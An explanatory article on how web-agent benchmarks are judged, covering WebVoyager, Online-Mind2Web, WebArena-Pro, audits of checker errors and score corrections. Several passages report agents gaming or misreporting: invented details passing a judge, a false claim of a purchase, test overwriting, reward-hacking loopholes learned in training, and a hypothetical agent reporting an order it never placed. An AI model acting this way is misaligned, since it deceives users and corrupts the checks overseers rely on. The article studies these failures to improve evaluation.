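*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces both an agent and a benchmark to test it, with 643 tasks on 15 public sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. The developers could write a complete and reasonably stable answer for only 22.3% of the tasks. The others were open-ended, had too many valid answers to list, or asked for something that changes, such as a flight price.

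People therefore judged the runs from the screenshots and actions. Because this is slow, He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as an LLM judge, giving it the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. On 300 runs, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time with one screenshot, 81.3% with three, and 85.3% with all of them.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. GPT-4V passed 58.3% of these runs, and two judges who each passed that share at random would agree about 51% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

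κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.853 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.70

The human annotators agreed with each other about as well, with a kappa of 0.7 before they discussed their verdicts. An automatic judge therefore seemed good enough, and several developers later reported WebVoyager scores based entirely on one.

The choice of judge could change the ranking, though. He et al. ran their agent with three models and had the same three judge the results. The agent running Claude 3 Opus came last when GPT-4V or GPT-4o was the judge, and first when Claude 3 Opus was.

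The judge's instructions also let an agent pass with an invented detail, as long as no screenshot disproves it. If the agent's answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge has to go by the screenshot, but if the answer includes something that no screenshot shows, the judge has to accept it.

### Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks

By early 2025, some developers were reporting scores close to 90% on WebVoyager. To test how hard the tasks were, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, built a deliberately crude agent. It runs one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

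Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the crude agent solved 22% of a sample of them. Most of the tasks come from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recorded demonstrations. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the old tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference route. They kept or rewrote 191 tasks, took 34 from an earlier live version of Mind2Web, and wrote 75 new ones. *WebForge* (2026) cites a lower estimate from another project, which found that 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year.

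In one task, the user wants the shipping rate for a three-pound package from New York to Los Angeles. In others, the agent has to make a meme with a frog in the background or solve a chess puzzle. There are 83 easy tasks (up to five steps for a person), 143 medium ones and 74 hard ones (at least 11 steps). Xue and colleagues promise that when a task stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty, so the set will change over time.

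### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues also wrote a new LLM judge, WebJudge. Suppose the user wants to see used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB, with the most expensive first. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, attempted this task and set the year filter to 2001–2012. WebJudge handles such a run in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the key points from the instruction. Here they would be used cars, Mercedes-Benz, the years 2004–2012, and sorting by highest price.
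2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more. This matters for an agent like Operator, whose runs often produce more than 100 screenshots.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

Operator's run fails because the filter is too broad. A filter that is too narrow would also fail, because the judge's instructions require an exact match. When a task uses words such as "cheapest" or "newest", the agent has to use the site's sort function unless the page already shows every item. An agent that read three pages of prices and correctly picked the lowest could therefore fail.

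The instructions include examples of failures, such as a 2001–2012 filter where the task requires 2004–2012. Xue and colleagues probably wrote these rules with some of the benchmark's runs in mind, so WebJudge may agree with people slightly more often on this benchmark than on new tasks.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final message, which closes WebVoyager's loophole. Agents did run into that loophole. For example, when the user wanted Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, an agent called Browser Use listed Hondas in Wisconsin and California. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the leaderboard, also asks developers to leave all of the agent's own statements out of the action list, because they cause many false positives.

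But the final message is often what the user wanted. In one task, the user asks how much federal income tax they would owe on $158,500. An agent could get the right figure from an online calculator, report a different one to the user, and still pass.

### Agreement with people, and the gap in reported scores

For six agents, at least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares their verdicts with those of WebJudge running on o4-mini.

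| Agent | Success rate, human verdicts | Success rate, WebJudge | Runs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

The judge agrees with people 85.7% of the time on average, an improvement over 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. But four of the six agents failed about 70% of their tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people about 70% of the time on those four.

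WebJudge also makes errors that don't show up in the overall success rates because they largely cancel out. The percentages for Operator imply 49 disagreements in 300 runs, with WebJudge failing 29 runs that people had passed and passing 20 that people had failed. WebJudge is therefore much better at estimating an agent's overall score than at identifying which tasks went wrong.

Developers had reported WebVoyager scores of 87% for Operator and 89% for Browser Use. On Online-Mind2Web, human reviewers judged 61.3% of Operator's runs and 30.0% of Browser Use's runs successful. These gaps don't measure how much the old scores were inflated, because the new tasks are different and harder, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search. They also limited Browser Use to 25 steps with GPT-4o. Still, SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did about as well as three of the newer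 agents, which is hard to reconcile with the progress that WebVoyager scores seemed to show.

### Later scores depend on the judge

Agents have since scored much higher. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark's agent Handoff at 97.67% and a version of Yutori's Navigator at 97.3%, a difference of one task, both according to human reviewers. Careerflow is the leaderboard's official human evaluator. It describes itself as a third party with no stake in the result, but it charges the developers it judges $3,500 to review all 300 runs.

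Scores from other judges aren't directly comparable. Steel.dev lists Browser Use's cloud agent at 97.0%, but the company reported this result itself, using its own judge. It also gives both human and WebJudge scores for four agents tested by Yutori, which makes one of them:

| Agent | Human verdicts | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator (2025 version) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
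| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge scored three of these agents 12–14 points too low and the fourth slightly too high. In the original experiments, the average gap was 3.8 points. The two Claude agents also swap ranks depending on who judges them.

The harness matters here as well. Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* page lists GPT-5 at 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser Use.

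### An audit of WebVoyager

Xue and colleagues replaced WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tried to repair them in *Emergence WebVoyager*, where two annotators examined all 643 tasks.

Some instructions were ambiguous. One was to book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the designers only wanted the agent to find one. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had passed or would soon pass. Testers moved these dates forward in different ways, which affects the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. The answers to about 15% of the tasks, such as the men's 100-metre world record, were things a model might remember or find with one search.

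Developers had also run and judged the benchmark differently:

| Agent | Tasks used | Who judged the runs | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | An automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | An automatic judge, then people for runs it hadn't passed | 89% |
| Project Mariner, with tree search | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | 90.5% |

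Browser Use's procedure could correct false negatives but not false positives, because nobody reviewed the passes. Its developers also removed 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, the score would fall from 89% to about 81%. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars.

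The repaired benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task names the site the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent gets another attempt only if an outside problem, such as a site outage, caused the failure. Two researchers judge each run using written criteria for that task, and they agreed on 95.9% of verdicts.

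Under these rules, Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

Judging explains only part of the 18-point difference. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that finished on the wrong site. Some of them work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator. But OpenAI's figure is hard to defend in detail, because it is unclear which tasks the company removed or who judged the runs.

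### WebArena-Pro returns to private copies

Kerboua and colleagues wanted a wide range of sites without the problems of the live web, so WebArena-Pro has 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. The team adapted nine from existing open-source software and built the other 11 with help from AI. The harness restores the application's original data before each task.

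There are 300 tasks, each written separately rather than from a shared template. An agent can complete 204 of them in one application, while the other 96 require at least two. In one of those 96, the agent has to read a support ticket in one application and write a summary of it on a page in another. In 79 tasks, the agent needs information from audio or video, which it can request as a transcript or a set of still frames.

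While building the benchmark, Kerboua and colleagues had an agent try every draft task and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary errands an agent can do. In the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0% on a separate set of 100 easier development tasks and 29.3% on the 300 test tasks.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Each task has a rubric of action and outcome criteria, some of which have prerequisites. A criterion passes only if its own check passes and all of its prerequisites have passed. If bᵢ is 1 when criterion i passes and 0 when it fails, the partial score for a task with n criteria is

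S = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n,

and the task counts as a success only if S = 1. The dependencies therefore affect only the partial score, since a single failed criterion is enough to fail the task.

One task takes place in NextCloud, an application for storing files that also has a chat. The agent has to find news about a client meeting in a chat and record it in a file. The criteria are:

| | Type | What must be true |
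|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action | The agent viewed the chat history for Project Alpha |
| 2 | Action | The agent typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file |
| 3 | Outcome | The file says that the meeting has moved to next Thursday |
| 4 | Outcome | A file with that name exists in NextCloud |

Suppose that criterion 3 depends on criterion 4, because a file must exist before its contents can be checked. An agent that reads the chat and types the name but never creates the file passes the first two criteria and fails the others. It gets a partial score of 50% and fails the task.

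### The order of the graders

WebArena-Pro has three kinds of grader. A deterministic grader queries the application's data or looks for required text in the agent's answer. A heuristic grader looks for patterns in the URLs the agent visited and the actions it took. An LLM judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, reads the trajectory and the criterion.

If a criterion has one unambiguous expected result, such as an exact name in the answer, only the deterministic grader checks it. Otherwise, the graders run in the order above until one marks the criterion as passed.

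In the NextCloud example, Kerboua and colleagues have the LLM judge verify all four criteria, but the task also shows what each grader could do:

- Reading a chat changes nothing in the database, so a query can't settle criterion 1. The heuristic grader could check whether the agent opened the chat's address. If the agent found the message through a search instead, the judge would have to decide.
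- For criterion 2, the heuristic grader could look for a typing action that contains the file name.
- For criterion 3, the deterministic grader could search the file for "next Thursday". If the agent wrote "Thursday of next week", this search would fail, but the judge could recognise that the meaning is the same.
- A query for the file name is enough for criterion 4.

### When a later grader overturns a failure

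If one grader marks a failure, another grader checks the result again, which fixes the brittle text matching that caused many false negatives in WebArena. But no grader reviews a pass, so the later graders can only raise a score.

Suppose that, when an agent hasn't met a criterion, the three graders wrongly pass it 1%, 3% and 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

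1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 13.6%.

These rates are invented, and real errors would overlap, but the combined rate can never be lower than the most lenient grader's, so adding a strict database query before a lenient judge can't bring it below the judge's own rate.

In one run, the agent had to create a sales order from information in two other applications. It gathered the information and filled in the form, but it reached the 50-step limit before saving. The last screenshot showed the order as "Not Saved", and the run failed. A query for a saved order would return the right result every time. If the judge could override that query, the result would depend on whether it detected the "Not Saved" label at the end of a long and mostly successful run.

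The rule for unambiguous results should prevent this if whoever writes the criterion recognises that a query is enough. Publishing the number of criteria that passed only after an earlier grader rejected them would show how much the scores depend on the judge's leniency.

### How often the judge agrees with people

Kerboua and colleagues tested the judge on 300 runs, covering 50 tasks with each of six models. People labelled each of the roughly 130 criteria per model as satisfied or not. Qwen 3.6 27B's verdicts matched these labels on 89.5% of criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.6 did slightly better, at 90.5% and 90.6%. The team chose Qwen because it is cheap and anyone can download it, so its weights won't change between tests. Judging all 300 tasks costs less than $4.

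Agreement ranged from 96.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs to 83.1% on those of Gemma4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B itself. The six models did not include GPT 6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which have the highest scores on the benchmark, so the judge's accuracy on those two models' runs is less certain.

The 89.5% applies to single criteria and isn't the accuracy of the success rate, because each task verdict depends on several labels. With an average of 2.6 criteria per task and independent errors, the judge would label every criterion correctly in only about 75% of tasks. The share of wrong task verdicts should be well below 25%, because the other graders settle some criteria and an extra error doesn't matter if the task has already failed.

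### Results in different harnesses

The table shows the five coding agents, which can write and run code as well as use the browser, and three results from GenericAgent, a simpler browser harness.

| Harness | Model | All tasks | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
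| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct audio and video | 30.3% | 35.8% | 18.8% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma4 31B | 30.3% | 38.2% | 13.5% |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% |

The top three are within five tasks of each other, so their order means little. All the agents did worse when a task involved several applications. The drop was 15.1 points for Codex, 10.5 for Claude Code and 24.7 for Gemma4 31B.

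Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% in GenericAgent with transcripts and still frames, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a difference of 56 tasks. OpenCode gave the model a terminal, local files and the ability to start subagents, and GenericAgent had none of these. Gemini ran more than 1,100 terminal commands over the 300 tasks. These tools may have helped, but Kimi 3.1 Pro scored higher in OpenCode with 43 terminal commands, so a high score doesn't require heavy use of them.

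Running out of steps probably explains part of the difference. Across eight models in GenericAgent, 52% of failed runs reached the 50-step limit, compared with 32% of Gemini's failed runs in OpenCode.

Scores also differ between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Kerboua and colleagues reported a best result of 37.0%, also by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a 50-step limit. This differs from both of the model's later scores.

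### What grading the steps adds and costs

Checking actions can catch an agent that reaches the right answer without doing the work. WebArena-Pro needs this because it includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video about electronics shows any soldering. An agent that never opened the video would be right half the time by guessing.

This protection depends on what evidence the judge accepts. For the soldering task, one criterion required the agent to watch the video and find a soldering iron. In the published example, the judge marked this criterion as satisfied because the agent had clicked on the video and it was playing. The agent went on to examine ten frames, two of which showed a soldering iron. But an agent that opened the video, looked at nothing and guessed "yes" might also have passed.

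This may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 still passed some tasks that required media tools after Kerboua and colleagues removed those tools. They selected 43 tasks that an agent shouldn't be able to solve from titles, descriptions or thumbnails. The model passed 14.0% of them without the tools and 48.8% with them.

Separate criteria also give developers more information about a failure than a score of zero would. In one run, the agent wrote the right email but sent it to the wrong Leon, so the run passed the criterion for the content and failed the one for the recipient. Codex's average partial score was 75.0%, so many of its failed runs met some of the criteria.

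The disadvantage is that someone has to decide which steps are necessary, and a criterion can rule out a route that works. In the NextCloud task, a coding agent could create the "Client Meeting Update" file on its own machine and upload it. The user would have the right file with the right contents, but the agent would never have typed the name into NextCloud. Under a literal reading of criterion 2, this run fails. The agent passes only if the judge counts the upload as typing.

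## How often the verdicts are wrong

Estimating how often verdicts are wrong requires sampling runs, judging independently whether each one did the task as stated, and comparing that judgment with the checker's verdict. Examples of wrong verdicts are easy to collect but don't show how common they are. The choice of sample matters because false negatives occur only among runs the checker failed, and false positives only among runs it passed.

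### A second look at 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues sampled 158 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Sixty came from three agents on OSWorld-Verified. The other 98 were web-agent runs on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (questions that require searching the live web) and WorkArena (office tasks in ServiceNow's business software). The researchers practised their labelling rules on eight of the runs, which left 150.

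Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including the screenshots, and labelled it a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs where the models' verdicts or failure types differed, and 30 where they matched. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

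The checkers were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). The agent had done the task in 16 of these (10.7% of all runs), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7% of all runs). Another five runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
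| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the benchmarks. WebArena's rate is about twice what the larger WebArena-Lite audit found, but it comes from only five runs. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts, which is plausible because its checkers compare records and fields in ServiceNow and don't interpret free-text answers, but 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten. AssistantBench's problems came from the live web, where agents ran into a search engine that didn't work or a CAPTCHA.

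The 15.3% also depends on who reviews the verdicts. Among the 104 runs that people reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. That set deliberately included the hard cases, so reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary runs. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

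Most of the failures were genuine. In 36 of those 122 cases, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

The 10.7% is a share of failed runs, so its effect on a score depends on how many runs failed. An agent that scores 30% has failed 70% of its tasks, and correcting 10.7% of those verdicts would add about 7.5 points. For stronger agents, wrong verdicts probably make up a larger share of the failures. If a benchmark's checkers reject correct work on five of 100 tasks, an agent that does all 100 correctly will have five recorded failures, all due to wrong verdicts.

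Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were undeserved.

### Rules miss successes, and judges accept failures

All the web runs in that audit came from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by four models on the same four web benchmarks and WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena. Six experts examined passes as well as failures and judged whether each run had succeeded. A second expert also labelled some of the WebArena runs and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

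Lù and colleagues used the experts' labels to measure the precision and recall of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 LLM judges. Precision is the share of the runs a checker passed that really succeeded. Recall is the share of the runs that really succeeded that the checker passed.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge, with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
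| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge, with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge, with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The rules missed almost half of the real successes. No judge reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed had failed.

These percentages are easier to compare as counts. About 27% of the runs in this collection were real successes. For 1,000 such runs, the table's percentages would give roughly these results:

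| | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes passed, out of 270 | 151 | 224 |
| Real failures passed, out of 730 | 29 | 97 |
| Reported success rate | 18% | 32% |

The rules miss 119 of the 270 successes, which gives a recall of 56%. The error rate in the audit of failed runs can still be much lower, because those 119 are only about 15% of the 820 runs that the rules mark as failed.

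Rules tend to miss successes because someone has to write down in advance what a correct result looks like. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because only the park's name was allowed. A wrong answer rarely matches such a rule by accident.

Judges can recognise answers that nobody anticipated, but the agent's account often misleads them. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

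Rules also pass some runs that failed. On WebArena, their precision was 79.0%, so about a fifth of the runs they passed were failures. They passed about 26% of all runs there, so these false positives added five or six points to the average score. That is close to the top of the 1.4–5.2% range that Zhu and colleagues estimated with different agents. Missed successes had a larger effect, so the rules still understated every agent's success rate on WebArena.

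The judges in this study ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three newer models judge software fixes by 35 coding agents without running the tests. For the median agent, the judges accepted between 40% and 66% of the fixes that failed those tests. Judging code this way is harder than judging most web tasks, because plausible code can be wrong in ways that only running it reveals.

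### Testing the checkers with deliberate mistakes

Auditors can also construct a wrong run and see whether the checker passes it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. It made near-misses by removing one step from a task's reference actions or slightly changing one argument, and equivalent runs by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

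The checker made no errors on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near-miss and rejected only about half of the near-misses on average. The other 24 were airline tasks where an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison.

The checker never rejected an equivalent run, but this was an easy test because a database comparison ignores extra lookups. The test couldn't reveal tasks with more than one acceptable outcome, and Amazon had found such tasks in its audit of τ-bench.

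Zhang and colleagues also found faults in the checkers of five other benchmarks, and most of these faults made the checkers too lenient. This is consistent with the low recall in AgentRewardBench. A constructed near-miss shows that a checker has a gap, but agents may seldom make that mistake, so the share of faulty tasks doesn't measure how often agents pass undeservedly.

MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with 500 tasks, uses one LLM judge to grade every task. When given exactly the same answer twice, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were 6% off.

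Some faults never affect a verdict. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports saving a record when it hasn't, and the grader relies on that report. But the audit traced ten cases in which a verdict might depend on a defect, and no verdict changed.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues looked at the design of whole benchmarks. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist is built around two conditions:

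- **Task validity:** an agent can succeed at the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- **Outcome validity:** the checker passes a run if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

A task that an agent can solve by reading a hidden answer file violates the first condition, and a checker that ignores the word "not" violates the second.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including τ-bench, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The size of the distortion varied a lot:

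| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline | Empty replies and database dumps can pass | Up to 40 points too high |
| KernelBench (programming) | Tests vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a lenient judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
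| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

Several of these figures are worst cases. The τ-bench figure applies only to an agent that exploits the loopholes. The OSWorld figure is for one agent on the original Chrome tasks, and the 13 broken tasks are only 3.5% of the whole benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One of its checkers looked for the command `SLEEP` in a database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it as a command. Fixing this check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

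The checklist is better at finding missing safeguards than at showing whether existing ones worked. τ-bench got full marks for verifying its reference answers because its designers had checked them by hand, but Amazon's later audit found many wrong ones. GAIA also got full marks for stating its answer format, although following that format can make a correct answer fail.

### From an observed score to a true one

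If a checker's error rates are known, a tester can correct the score for them. Let θ be the true success rate, r the checker's recall, and f the share of real failures that it passes. The observed success rate p is then

p = θr + (1 − θ)f,

because passes come from both real successes and real failures. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a method for calculating confidence intervals.

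In the AgentRewardBench example, the rules passed 56% of the real successes and 4% of the real failures. If an agent scores 30% under those rules, its true success rate is

θ = (0.30 − 0.04) / (0.56 − 0.04) = 0.50, or 50%.

The GPT-4o judge passed 83% of the successes and 13% of the failures, so it would give the same agent 48%. That looks accurate, but only because the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel at this success rate. They don't cancel for much weaker or stronger agents:

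| True success rate | Score under the rules | Score under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 48% |
| 90% | 51% | 76% |

When an agent fails often, the judge passes more failed runs by mistake than it rejects successful ones, so it overstates the agent's success rate. With these error rates, that happens when the true success rate is below about 43%. Above that, the judge understates it.

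Dividing by 0.52 also magnifies sampling error, so an error of three points in the observed score becomes almost six points in the corrected one. The recall and false-positive rate are estimates too, which adds further uncertainty.

A checker's error rates depend partly on the agent it is checking, so these rates don't apply to every agent. The best score on the original WebArena is 74.3%, and putting it into the formula with the rules' error rates gives an impossible true success rate of 135%. Newer agents must satisfy the rules more often when they succeed, perhaps because they follow the expected answer format more closely.

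### When two agents swap places

If a checker has the same error rates for two agents, it can't reverse their order as long as it passes successes more often than failures. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (r − f), so under the rules above, a ten-point lead shrinks to 5.2 points, which chance can more easily hide.

The order can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose agent A succeeds more often than agent B but answers in long sentences, so the checker misses more of its successes. These numbers are invented:

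| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Share of successes passed | 50% | 62% |
| Share of failures passed | 4% | 4% |
| Observed success rate | 27% | 30% |

Li gives the general condition. Write Δθ for A's true lead over B, and Δr and Δf for the differences between A's and B's values of r and f. A's observed lead is then

(r_B − f_B)Δθ + θ_A Δr + (1 − θ_A)Δf.

The first term is A's real lead, shrunk by the checker's errors, and the other two come from the checker treating the agents differently. If those two add up to a negative number that is larger in size than the first term, B scores higher. In the example, the first term is +2.9 points and the second is −6.0, so A trails by 3.1. Close comparisons are the most easily reversed because a small difference in how the checker treats the agents can outweigh a small real lead.

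Something similar happened on WebArena. These are the success rates that Lù and colleagues report:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the rules and the judge. Judging by the percentages, each of these two agents had only 78 tasks, so the experts' gap is seven tasks and the rules' gap is three, and chance could account for either. The rules distort Claude's result more, cutting its lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 22 points in the experts' scores to about one.

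Li reanalysed these runs and found that such reversals are uncommon. In 90 comparisons, each using one of 15 checkers and one pair of agents, the checker reversed the order of the two agents' scores in four. Much more often, in 27 comparisons, the experts' labels showed a statistically significant gap between the agents but the checker's verdicts did not.

All 15 checkers accepted Claude's failed runs more often than the other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, and Llama's less often. This may be because a stronger agent's failed runs look more like successes. With only four agents, the pattern could be a coincidence, but Li found the same relationship among the 35 coding agents.

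Li also compared judges with the database check on τ-bench. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check does not measure. If the habit broke the company's written policy, the judge may have been right to penalise it.

Correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates can make a reversal worse. In the invented example, using the average recall of 56% for both agents gives A a score of 44% and B a score of 50%, so B's false lead grows from three points to six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this amplification affects any method that shares error rates between models. On AgentRewardBench, Li found that correcting one agent's score with another's error rates raised the average error in comparing the two agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

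A safer method is to have people label both agents' runs on the same random sample of tasks. Judges' verdicts on the remaining tasks can then improve precision slightly. In Li's simulations with 80 labelled tasks from AgentRewardBench, adding the verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by about 13% compared with using human labels alone.

### Ranking agents and training them

Either kind of error can distort a ranking more than the other. Errors that affect all agents equally shrink the gaps between them, while errors that affect some agents more can change their order. Among strong agents, false negatives usually matter more because most runs are real successes. If an agent has a 90% success rate, a checker that misses 10% of successes lowers its score by nine points, while one that passes 10% of failures raises it by only one. For an agent with a 10% success rate, the first checker lowers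 the score by one point and the second raises it by nine.

False positives usually do more damage than false negatives when developers use the verdicts to train a model. In a simple method called rejection fine-tuning, the developer generates many runs, keeps those that the checker passes, and trains the model to imitate them. A false positive therefore trains the model to repeat a failure, while a false negative removes a useful example, which the developer can often replace by generating more runs.

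In the 1,000-run example, the rules would keep 180 runs, of which 16% are failures. The GPT-4o judge would keep 321, of which 30% are failures. The judge would keep more successful runs, but the rules would give a training set with a smaller share of failures. Lù and colleagues use precision as their main measure for this reason.

Reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks repeatedly and learns from the verdicts, can also teach the model to exploit loopholes that agents rarely find by accident. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-processing task whose checker compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. A program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a test, this checker wrongly passes only agents that happen to make that mistake, but in training it would reward a model for learning to make it.

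## What the success rules reward and what they do not see

A checker can apply its rule correctly and still pass a run that the user would complain about, because the rule covers only part of what the user wants. One VisualWebArena task, buying the cheapest red blanket in a shop, shows how much the benchmarks differ in what they leave unchecked.

### Five ways to run one errand

Suppose an agent has a customer's account and saved payment card, and attempts the errand in five different ways:

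- Clean purchase: it sorts the red blankets by price, orders the cheapest and reports the order.
- Newsletter: it does the same, but also subscribes the customer to the shop's newsletter.
- Lucky guess: it orders the first red blanket in the search results without looking at any other price, and this happens to be the cheapest.
- Question: it finds the right blanket, sees that delivery takes three weeks, and stops to ask whether the customer still wants it.
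- False report: it puts the right blanket in the cart, never places the order, and tells the customer that the blanket is on its way.

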